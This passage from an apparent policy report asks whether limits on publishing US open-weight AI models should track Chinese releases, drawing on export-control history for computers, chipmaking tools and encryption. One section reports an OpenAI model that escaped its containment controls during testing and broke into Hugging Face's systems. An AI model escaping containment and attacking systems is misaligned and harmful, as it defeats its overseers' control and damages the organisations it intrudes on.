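| 9 | 2.36% | 136% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 159% |

All ten releases pass, although the risk has more than doubled by the eighth. In the earlier notation, each release adds H(cₖ) − H(cₖ₋₁), where cₖ is the capability of the k-th model. The intermediate terms cancel, so the ten releases together add H(c₁₀) − H(c₀). A single jump to the tenth model would add the same harm, and the rule would have forbidden it.

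Bengio and colleagues also warn, in an international assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, that increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial total rise, even if each one seems acceptable. They add that estimating the risk added by any one release is complex and depends on the context, so officials may not notice the total rising.

The problem comes from the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against the second, every model can look safe while the combined danger becomes unacceptable. An indexed limit uses the second baseline by design. Officials could also check each release against a fixed baseline, and in the example a cap of 2 per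 cent would have stopped the eighth release. If the tolerance is a percentage, the permitted increase also grows with the risk, from 0.10 percentage points for the first release in the table to 0.24 for the tenth.

An American release cannot directly raise a limit tied only to Chinese models, which partly restrains the growth in risk. The risk keeps growing only if Chinese developers respond with something stronger. They might do so by learning from the American weights, even if nobody is trying to move the limit. Note 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule lacked this restraint because it counted published models from every country. But even a Chinese-only limit with no tolerance would not hold down the total risk, because Chinese companies could take all ten steps themselves and the limit would rise with each one.

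### Market share and defensive use

It is easier to support the claim that American industry loses business when models are withheld. Just Security reports that many American companies already use Chinese open models. Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. NTIA expected American open models to discourage other countries from building their own and to help the United States shape international norms for AI. Developing countries that can use American open models might also rely less on models from rival states. If American companies have to wait while Chinese ones publish, these advantages go to China, and businesses that have built products on a Chinese model may be slow to switch back.

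An incident in July 2026 added a security argument. Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a large website for sharing AI models, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Just Security, the attack came from an OpenAI model that had got past its containment controls during testing. The attack involved many thousands of actions, so Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help sort through the records.

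Hugging Face's team first tried leading models through commercial services. According to the company's account, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*, the team had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), summarising a Reuters story, describes fears that American safeguards against hacking could drive customers to Chinese developers.

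The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for indexing US release limits to what rivals have published, because the problem came from safeguards on hosted services, not from a US limit on publishing weights. American companies could fix it by giving verified security teams a less restricted version of their hosted models.

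The incident also shows a tension in the case for matching releases. If an American equivalent of GLM-5.2 adds no harm because attackers already have GLM-5.2, it should add no defensive benefit either, because defenders have it too. Any benefit must come from differences between the models, such as an American developer's reputation, technical support or freedom from Chinese control, and those differences could attract attackers as well.

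Restrictions on Chinese software probably matter more to defenders than to attackers. A bank or government agency may have rules against using it, while a criminal gang has no such rules. An American model could therefore help a hospital's security team a good deal while hardly helping an extortionist. This is a better argument for matching releases than the claim that they change nothing, but it depends on who would adopt the model, which an index doesn't measure.

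Defenders also benefit from getting a model before attackers do. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai cited the risk of misuse when it let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, in controlled settings before widening access. It published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. This gave the partners time to look for the software flaws that GLM-5.3 could find. An American model with the same score might find different flaws, and under a safe harbour its developer could release it to defenders and attackers on the same day.

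## How did US export law decide that a product was available abroad?

Until the early 1970s, US law let officials restrict exports to the Soviet bloc even when the bloc could easily buy the same product from another country. Congress changed this in 1977. It told the President not to control products that were freely available elsewhere unless national security required it, and it kept that principle in the Export Administration Act of 1979. But nobody seemed to have the job of finding out what was available, as GAO, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out in 1979. (It was then called the General Accounting Office.)

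The Commerce Department set up a small foreign availability division in 1983. Congress wanted fewer products under control, so in 1985 it amended the Act to turn the division into an Office of Foreign Availability and ordered Commerce to write rules for its decisions. By May 1987 the office had 19 staff and a yearly budget of about $1.2 million, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). Its staff had to judge products as different as disk drives, aerial film and precision grinding machines.

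The rules are still in Part 768 of the federal trade regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Most of the current text dates from 1996, but it has the same four criteria that GAO described in 1988.

### The four-part test

A product has to meet all four criteria. One piece of evidence is usually not enough to show that it meets a criterion, so claimants are expected to combine several.

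| Criterion | What it means | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the product itself or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, a local advertisement |
| From a non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The maker's name and address, a list of components and their origins |
| In sufficient quantity | There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective | Signs of serial production, large stocks or spare factory capacity |
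| Of comparable quality | It has the characteristics named in the control and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life | A sample, manuals, a user's statement, a laboratory comparison |

The third criterion, sufficient quantity, is stricter than it looks. For China and the other "controlled countries" on the Bureau's list, it means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American sales would not add significantly to its military strength. If an army needs 500 machines and foreign firms can supply only 20, the product fails the test, even if those 20 are excellent. The definition also shows that Congress was thinking of foreign states, since officials had to consider what a state could obtain but not what a lone criminal could.

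Under the second criterion, claimants should say how much the foreign product draws on American technology. This could complicate a claim based on a Chinese model distilled from an American one. The model would still come from a foreign source, however, because the definition requires only that its developer be outside US jurisdiction.

The test covers only products that the government controls for national security. If it also controls a product for foreign policy reasons, such as human rights, a finding of foreign availability does not have to remove that control. The test also excludes encryption products that moved from the munitions list to Commerce's list in 1996.

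### From a claim to a decision

Anyone can file a claim that a product is available abroad. A company that has been denied a licence has 90 days to argue that its customer could buy the same thing abroad. If it succeeds, the licence covers only the products, countries and quantities in its application. Commerce must still refuse the licence if the sale itself would make the control ineffective. The procedure is also not supposed to free a product from control through a series of small approvals. An AI index that compared each release only with the previous one would lack this safeguard.

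A broader claim asks Commerce to remove the licence requirement altogether. Companies, trade associations and the government's technical advisory committees for particular industries can file one at any time. The Secretary of Commerce can also open a case without a claim.

Commerce first checks whether the claim contains enough evidence to justify an assessment. If it does, the department publishes a notice and asks the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and others for information. These agencies may comment on drafts, but the Secretary of Commerce decides. For a claim from industry, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide, and Commerce has to announce the outcome within five. Advisory committees are supposed to get an answer in 90 days. Cases that the Secretary opens have no deadline.

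During the Cold War, a positive finding did not immediately allow sales to the Soviet bloc. The United States coordinated its controls on the bloc and China through COCOM, a committee of allied governments, so the State Department had to propose the change there. COCOM had up to four months to consider it. If the members could not agree by then, the US government had to act alone, according to a Tech Monitor report on a later computer case.

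The President could also keep the control by deciding that its removal would harm national security. This national security override lasted six months, during which the US government had to negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign supply. The President could add another twelve months, for a maximum of 18, by certifying to Congress that the talks were making progress. If the product was still available abroad when the override expired, Commerce had to lift the control.

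The duty to negotiate assumes that a foreign government can cut off the supply. Beijing could not cut off the supply of weights already in circulation, so negotiations over a published model could almost never succeed, and each override would only delay the end of the control.

Two other provisions resemble parts of an indexed limit. When Commerce lifts controls on a product because it is available abroad, it must also lift them on similar but less sophisticated products, much as a safe harbour covers every model below the rival's level. Commerce can also reverse an earlier finding and restore the control if conditions change.

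### The AT-class computers of 1989

In the best-known use of the test, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced on 18 July 1989 that American companies could sell a broad range of desktop computers to the Soviet bloc more freely. The range included the Apple Macintosh Plus, the IBM PS/2 and computers compatible with IBM's AT, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989). Most used Intel's 80286 processor or an equivalent.

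By then, manufacturers in many countries were making AT clones, machines that ran the same software as IBM's. Michael Liikala, a regional director at the Commerce Department, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the department had found similar computers readily available from suppliers in 11 countries, some of them in Eastern Europe. The department also had evidence that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling AT-compatible machines. If they were, Liikala said, it was "silly to recommend against U.S. sales to Eastern Europe". American computer makers had complained that the controls put them at a disadvantage.

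Assembly inside the bloc is strong evidence on the first criterion, because a country that makes a product has access to it. It is weaker evidence on quantity. Liikala counted countries rather than manufacturers or machines, and a few workshops in Budapest could not have equipped the Soviet armed forces. The foreign origin of the clones was also debatable, since they depended on an American processor or a copy of one. But in the cases GAO had examined two years earlier, Commerce officials essentially assumed that a product was foreign unless they had clear evidence that it contained controlled American parts.

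Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called a news conference the next day to disagree. He argued that the decision would probably endanger national security by giving the Soviet military important capabilities it did not yet have. Under the test, this amounted to claiming that the bloc could not already get enough machines of that quality, which directly contradicted Commerce's finding.

Cheney lost the dispute, and the final order took effect on 15 August, four weeks after the announcement. It went further than Mosbacher had, adding laptops and more powerful versions of the PS/2, according to Tech Insider's *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products*. COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989) reported that COCOM's 17 members lifted their restrictions on the same day. Evidence about AT clones does not by itself explain why the order covered more powerful machines.

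The politics of that summer probably helped, since President Bush had just returned from a successful trip to Eastern Europe and relations with Moscow were improving. A similar finding in a tenser year might have led to an override. The case shows that foreign supply could end an export control even when the Pentagon publicly objected, but it is poor evidence that the four criteria alone decided the matter.

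### How the programme performed

By GAO's count, Commerce had begun 35 formal assessments of foreign availability by July 1987 and finished nine. Only two led to decontrol because of foreign supply, one for automatic saws that cut silicon wafers and the other for a type of infrared laser detector. In three more cases, involving floppy disks and two kinds of laboratory spectrometer, officials decided that the existing rules did not require a licence. The remaining four products stayed under control because Commerce found no foreign availability.

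| Assessments up to July 1987 | Number | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 9 | 16 months | 28 months |
| Still open | 26 | 10 months so far | 47 months so far |

Commerce's own standard was 90 days. Even the fastest of the nine took six months.

Commerce disputed GAO's count, saying it had completed 67 of 84 assessments by October 1987. But this figure included studies for other purposes, such as reviews of COCOM's lists and of foreign policy controls. Only 24 of the 67 concerned decontrol, and some of those ended without a published determination. GAO's narrower count is a better guide to what a company could expect when it filed a formal claim.

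Collecting evidence took much of the time. A foreign product's manufacturer and its Soviet bloc customers knew the most about its components, sales and military uses, but they had little reason to help Commerce. Analysts relied on brochures, trade journals, factory visits and whatever the intelligence agencies could share. The typical case took seven months to reach a first draft. Evidence for an AI assessment would be easier to collect, because officials could download the foreign model and test it themselves.

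The other main cause of delay was disagreement with the Defense Department. The law required Commerce to consult Defense but not to get its consent. But GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding that Defense opposed. In one case more than three years had passed since Defense replied. Commerce officials said that Defense often challenged draft findings of foreign availability but had never challenged a draft that found none. GAO found Defense's evidence in two disputed cases generally inconclusive because it came mainly from the department's own engineers and consultants.

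The Commerce and Defense departments could not agree on how to share their files. Commerce invited Defense to read its evidence at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff for that and wanted photocopies. Each accused the other of withholding information.

Delays continued even after the President had made a decision. Defense asked for national security overrides in four cases, and by the end of June 1987 the President had declined three, on jig grinders (a kind of precision machine tool), wire bonders and 16-bit microcomputers. Commerce did not publish its finding on jig grinders until December. COCOM lifted its controls on the microcomputers in October as part of a wider review, but Commerce still had not published its finding on them when GAO reported in February 1988.

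Commerce blamed some of the slowness on the lack of legal deadlines for most cases, and cited a February 1987 National Academy of Sciences study that had identified the same weakness. Congress was then considering bills under which a licence requirement would lapse if Commerce missed its deadline. Part 768 now sets deadlines, but it does not make the requirement lapse if Commerce misses them.

The programme had therefore done little by 1987 to achieve what Congress wanted. In testimony that March, GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) reported that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products. Some companies told GAO that industry would not use the procedure unless it produced results. The programme produced more results in the second half of 1987, including new findings on wire bonders, jig grinders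 and a chemical compound, and industry began to file more claims.

### Chinese etching tools

A later case, about anisotropic plasma dry etching tools, is much closer to the argument about AI because the foreign supplier was in China and the product was central to the chip industry. These tools use electrically charged gas to cut fine, straight-sided patterns into silicon wafers. Chipmakers use them to make components for phones and computers, as well as for radar and military communications.

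The United States required a licence to send China any tool designed to etch features of 65 nanometres or less with a stated degree of evenness across the wafer. On 16 July 2014, after what Silicon Semiconductor describes as years of discussion, the trade association SEMI filed a claim that a Chinese company was making comparable tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had taken over the assessments, opened a case in September. It gave the public 15 days to comment and, in its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), asked for the names of Chinese models and makers, production figures and any test results, among other things.

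Officials then went to China, where they visited a company that made etching tools meeting the control's technical limits and a chip factory that was using a Chinese-made tool. They concluded that the equipment met all four criteria (Federal Register, 2015). Seeing a tool in use at a factory is better evidence than a brochure. However, the published notice gives no production figures or test results, so outsiders cannot check the findings on quantity and quality.

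Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn signed the determination on 4 February 2015 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Foreign Availability Determination*, 2015), about a month past the four-month deadline. The control stayed in place at first because the United States shared it with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that had replaced COCOM as the forum for coordinating such lists. In May 2015 the Bureau let exporters use a licence exception for civilian customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*, 2015). The Wassenaar members agreed in December to drop the control, and the United States removed it from its own list in September 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016), 26 months after SEMI's claim.

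### What survived the 2018 reform

The 1979 Act lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force. Congress repealed most of the Act in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Hogan Lovells' *Export control reform 2.0* (2018) explains. The repeal covered section 5, which contained the foreign availability test, according to notes in the U.S. Code (2019).

The new Act kept a preference for controls that allies share, and it directed officials to consider how controls affect the US economy and American technological leadership. Three years later, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) still presented Congress with the old argument from foreign availability.

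Part 768 is still in the regulations, but it is outdated. In June 2026 it still cited the repealed sections of the 1979 Act and provided for reviews by "the former COCOM regime". Its list of controlled countries included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which are now NATO allies. A company could presumably still file a claim, but it is much less clear whether it could hold Commerce to the deadlines now that Congress has repealed the law behind them.

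### New controls on chipmaking tools

In October 2022, the Bureau restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips before the other Wassenaar members had agreed. Companies objected that buyers could get some of the tools from other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) shows that this objection sometimes helped. One company pointed out that an entry on machines for depositing thin layers of cobalt covered tools that were available abroad and that chipmakers had used for over a decade to make older chips. The Bureau agreed that the entry was too broad and dropped it.

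The 2023 rule also put etching tools back on the list, in the same entry that the 2015 case had emptied. The new limit covers far more precise machines than the old one did, which chipmakers need for the newest three-dimensional transistors. The Bureau said these machines were available only from Wassenaar members, which do not include China. The rule was consistent with the 2015 finding, because Chinese firms had shown only that they could make the older tools.

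The Bureau's attitude to Chinese supply had changed by 2023, though. In 2015 it treated a Chinese toolmaker's success as a reason to lift a control. Its 2023 rule restricted exports of listed parts and equipment that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking tools, because Chinese production would weaken the other controls. With an AI index, the US government would relax its release limits as Chinese developers advanced, while using chip restrictions to slow them. If those restrictions worked, they would also hold down the limit on what American companies may publish.

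The Bureau could reverse its decision on etching tools because they are physical machines that need support. Chinese factories could keep any tools they had bought while the control was lifted, but the Bureau could stop new sales and make the existing machines harder to run. Equipment suppliers typically keep staff on site to help operate their tools, and the new rules restrict Americans from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories. Lifting the control by mistake would still have done harm, but later officials could have limited it.

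Officials spent almost seven months on a claim about etching tools and inspected a factory in China before making a decision that their successors could partly reverse. A decision to allow the release of weights would be permanent, because users of published weights need no spare parts, technicians or further shipments from the developer. It would therefore need evidence at least as good.

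## How were limits on powerful computers raised as supply spread?

Officials could lift the control on older etching tools permanently, but powerful computers were a harder problem because ordinary machines kept catching up with the supercomputers of a few years before. The US government therefore set a numerical limit and raised it repeatedly. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat any computer rated above 195 units as a supercomputer subject to special safeguards. By 2002 an American company could sell China a machine rated at 190,000 units without a licence.

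### How officials rated a computer

The unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and the full name of the measure was composite theoretical performance. Engineers began with R, the number of arithmetic operations (in millions) that a processor could complete each second at its best. They then adjusted R for W, the word length, which is the number of binary digits the processor handles at once:

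rating = R × (1/3 + W/96)

The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit words and 2/3 for 32-bit words. A processor completing 600 million operations a second therefore rated 600 MTOPS if it worked on 64-bit words and 400 MTOPS if it worked on 32-bit ones. For a machine with several processors, the engineers combined the ratings and adjusted somewhat for how the parts were connected. An ordinary 1998 personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II rated about 408 MTOPS.

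Anyone with a data sheet could do this calculation, and the result did not depend on the software. But the rating measured only theoretical performance, and real programs often wait for data from memory. GAO reported that in December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They still thought the measure was good enough for single machines. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that it was out of date because it did not account for memory speed or newer processor designs.

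### The two-bound method

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a Stanford University study of where the limit should be. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that a control on computers makes sense only if some important military tasks need powerful computers, some countries of concern can carry out those tasks, and the computers can be controlled. It used these premises to derive a lower and an upper bound for the limit.

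The lower bound, L, is the rating of the fastest machine that a country of concern can get whatever the US government does. It is the larger of two numbers: the rating of the fastest Western machine too widespread to control, and that of the fastest machine such countries already have. The upper bound, U, is the smallest rating that any important military task above L requires. A limit T is then useful if

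L ≤ T < U

With a limit below L, the government would be trying to control machines it can't control, and with a limit at U or above, it would be allowing access to computing power it could still withhold.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one cluster of military tasks, including acoustic sensor development and some kinds of radar processing, started at about 7,000, and another at about 10,000. US military forecasters, for example, used machines rated at 10,625 to predict regional weather at a resolution of 45 kilometres. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would have protected almost everything that the government could still protect.

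But L keeps rising. The researchers expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. When L passes 7,000, the first cluster of tasks can no longer be protected, and the second sets the new upper bound. The method fails if L passes the last task worth protecting, or if it comes so close to the speed of the fastest existing machine that nothing is left to control.

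The researchers decided which machines were beyond control by considering their size, age, price, numbers and sales channels, and how easily a buyer could upgrade them. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of one machine for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with the small one and add processors later without telling the company. The researchers assumed that machines like this became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale, but acknowledged that some models might take only one.

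An indexed limit on AI models would use only a version of L, but Goodman and colleagues also needed U to tell whether a limit at that level still protected anything. If every dangerous use of AI were possible with models below the rival's level, the index would keep rising without protecting anyone, and officials could not tell this from the index alone.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) applied the same method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find tasks that were extremely important, within the reach of a country of concern, and impossible without a computer the United States could still withhold.

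### Country tiers, thresholds and notice periods

The rules that took effect in January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1 consisted of 28 countries, mainly in Western Europe, plus Japan, Canada and a few others. Exports to them needed no licence.
- Tier 2 had 106 countries, including South Korea, South Africa, Poland and most of Latin America.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was lower for military customers, and for those who might spread nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, than for civilian ones.
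- Tier 4 had seven countries, among them Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and exports to them were practically banned.

The table gives the rating, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence.

| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian | Tier 3, military |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
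| January 2001 | No licence (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No licence | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit for tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. The increases were very uneven. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least once a year, but the first increase took three and a half years. By their forecast, ordinary machines would have passed the 7,000 limit about two years before it changed.

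Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a customer in tier 3 was civilian or military. This was difficult in China, where the distinction could depend on information that only the US government had. Companies soon shipped several machines without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

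Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any one of the Departments of Defense, Energy and State objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit each machine after delivery, which let it confirm where the computer was but not what its owner used it for.

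The act also slowed later increases. A higher notice level could take effect only 180 days after the President sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, every militarily significant use at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. In August 2000 the licence limit for tier 3 rose immediately to 28,000, but exporters still had to give notice of sales above 12,500 until February 2001.

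### Did American computers count as foreign supply?

In two reports of September 1998, GAO examined the evidence behind the 1996 increase, most of it from the first Stanford study, by Goodman and colleagues. GAO found that the study had not backed up its central claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were available worldwide and beyond control. Goodman and colleagues had no hard data on how many had leaked to countries of concern or what it would cost to stop them. Their criteria were also vague. They said tracking could become difficult with 200 machines in use or with several thousand.

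The study also left out an assessment its sponsors had requested of what countries of concern could do with the machines. Its principal author told GAO the government did not have the necessary information. The government raised the limits without doing its own assessment. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit for tier 3 at 2,000 when their main study said anything below 4,000 was already uncontrollable.

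GAO then looked for foreign availability, which legally requires a supplier outside US jurisdiction, and found hardly any. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to obey US controls. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, but two said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third did not provide usable figures. One German company had made a few sales to tier 3 countries, and a British one had never sold a machine outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls of their own. According to GAO, American exporters could not name any tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign competitor.

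Commerce replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It said that worldwide availability mattered instead, regardless of who had made the machines. GAO pointed out that the law still used the older concept, and that Commerce had told Congress six months earlier that controls should be set above the level of foreign availability.

Commerce had a point about leakage. A weapons laboratory can use a reseller's computer whether it was designed in California or Tokyo, and German officials told GAO that they did not enforce US restrictions on the resale of American machines that had been exported without a licence. But if American companies supply nearly all the machines, American rules still affect how many there are. After the 1996 increase in the limits, US exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 machines in fiscal year 1995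 to 3,330 in 1997. Sales on that scale could then become evidence for raising the limits again. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly complained to GAO that the United States helped to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Note 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule could become circular in the same way, because it counted American models as well as foreign ones.

Whether a computer counted as "uncontrollable" also depended partly on the rules. Goodman's second study proposed that officials judge each computer by the highest rating it could reach after upgrades rather than by its factory rating. GAO thought this would bring some supposedly uncontrollable machines back under control. When GAO reviewed the July 1999 increase, it could not assess the justification because the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" were not clearly defined and did not appear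 in any law or regulation.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

Nobody needed a licence to export the Pentium II computers mentioned earlier, and a buyer could link many of them in a cluster, which divides a problem into parts and works on them at the same time. On paper, 17 of these computers add up to about 7,000 MTOPS, the tier 3 civilian limit at the time.

A cluster performs below the combined rating of its machines because they spend time exchanging results. Goodman and colleagues described a weather model running on a cluster of up to 16 workstations, each rated at about 40 MTOPS. The combined rating was as much as 640 MTOPS, but the cluster took four times as long as a single-processor Cray supercomputer rated at 500. They therefore decided that clusters should not set the lower bound, but warned that the technology was developing quickly.

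Clustering developed quickly enough to defeat the limits on individual computers. By May 1999, clusters of off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set for tier 3 in August 2000. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, said that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". GAO concluded in December 2000 that a control system based on individual machines could not keep computing power from countries of concern.

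Clusters had drawbacks. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, though this mattered less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems could not be divided among machines, including certain battlefield tasks that need an immediate answer. A limit on single machines might still have been useful for those tasks, but nobody had identified how many of them were important to a foreign military, so the government could not say what the remaining control achieved.

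Officials could have raised the limit to match the performance of clusters, as one proposal suggested, and admitted that the lower bound exceeded the computing power that most military uses needed. Or they could have tried to control the equipment that connects the machines, but manufacturers around the world already sold it cheaply. The White House discussed clusters in its reports of February and August 2000 but did not use them to set the limit.

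### Raising the limit on a forecast

The August 2000 increase was based on what the computer industry expected to sell. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, but manufacturers expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn. By the official estimate, a machine with four of these would reach about 24,000. The industry also expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The White House set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

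This approach avoids a limit that is already out of date when it takes effect, but it relies on forecasts from companies that want a higher limit, and those forecasts can be wrong. The Bush administration justified its increase to 190,000 by citing the expected spread of machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, but GAO later found that this "has not materialized", according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. Only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine, and Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had released none with more than 16 of the chips.

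The White House also said little about the military uses of the computers that could be exported under the new limits. The 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers rated up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that used machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000. The August 2000 report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications. Although the law required it, the report did not explain how even those 22 would affect national security if Russia or China acquired the computers. Defense officials told GAO that they had lacked the resources for a new review. GAO reached a similar conclusion about the January 2001 increase.

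### Proposals for an index and a new metric

Some experts wanted the limit to move by formula. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and favoured indexing levels of performance. By 2000 there were two more detailed proposals, which GAO described without endorsing either.

Sandia National Laboratories outlined an index based on sales. Every six months, or when industry asked, the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to determine which American processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The limit would be a multiple of the rating of one such processor. A company might also have to sell a few hundred machines at home before exporting them freely. The index would have used actual sales instead of forecasts, but some experts doubted that the data would be reliable. A US official objected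 that the index had nothing to do with national security.

The other proposal used the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers that two universities update twice a year. A computer would need a licence if it was fast enough to make the list, or to reach a higher position such as 250th. The ranking came from a public test that others could repeat, and one or two new chips would not suddenly shift the limit. But a computer's rank does not show how useful it is to a weapons designer. China's draft condition for AI models, a place in the global top ten, has the same weakness.

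The government adopted neither index and changed the metric instead. In April 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind found in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. A machine that can perform a trillion of these operations a second therefore rates 0.9 if it has vector processors and 0.3 if it has ordinary ones. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75, so only the vector machine needed a licence. The control now focused on specialised machines that were hard to imitate, but a buyer could still link ordinary machines together after delivery.

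### Rival supply and mass-market growth

Most of these increases had a basis other than foreign competition, though people who cite computers as a precedent for an AI index often treat them all as responses to it.

| Year | Change | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Commerce freed early personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT | Mass production by manufacturers around the world |
| 1989 | Commerce freed AT-class desktop computers | A finding that foreign companies supplied them, some from inside the Soviet bloc |
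| 1994 | Supercomputer definition rose from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS | Technical progress, industry pressure and talks with Japan |
| 1996 | First limits under the tier system | A study of American machines already on sale worldwide |
| 1999–2002 | Five further increases for tier 3 | Growth of the mass market, partly forecast by industry |

Only the 1989 decision rested on a formal finding of foreign availability. Japan was a serious rival in supercomputers by the early 1980s, but instead of lifting controls, the United States agreed with Japan in 1984 to coordinate their exports. The United States could make that agreement with an ally, but a similar one with China over open-weight models would be much harder to reach.

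A limit tied strictly to rivals' own machines would also have been far lower than the actual one. In 1998 US officials believed that China's best computers rated about 2,500 MTOPS, India's about 2,000 and Russia's no more than that. American companies could sell civilian customers in those countries machines rated up to 7,000. China had announced a new Galaxy-series computer rated at 13,000, but US officials had not been able to confirm the claim. If they had accepted it, a limit tied to Chinese computers would have risen fivefold without anyone outside China having tested the machine.

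## Why did foreign encryption products not free American ones for years?

Encryption software is the closest precedent for open-weight models because anyone can copy it at no cost and send it abroad in seconds, whereas computers have to be built and shipped. By 1993 foreign companies were selling encryption much stronger than the American export limit allowed, yet most American companies could not freely export comparable products until 2000.

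Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. The US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and businesses around the world adopted it. DES uses 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. Walker (1993), president of the American security company Trusted Information Systems (TIS), told a House subcommittee that a machine that needed 176 years to try every DES key could try every 40-bit key in less than a day.

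### The 40-bit limit

Until late 1996 the State Department controlled encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Companies could export DES for financial uses and to American subsidiaries abroad, but the government usually refused other export applications, even for friendly countries. Americans could use any encryption within the United States.

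Walker's own company, TIS, had written a program for encrypting email, and the British Ministry of Defence was interested in using it for unclassified messages. TIS could not export the program even to the British government. It produced a 40-bit version and quickly got approval for it, but found no customer at home or abroad who would accept such a short key.

Software companies complained most about export limits on larger products that merely included encryption. Walker described a computer company that had lost two sales in Western Europe, worth about $80 million in total, because it could not export the encryption built into its system. Foreign sellers advertised that their products had no such limits. The Estonian company Cybernetica promised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions."

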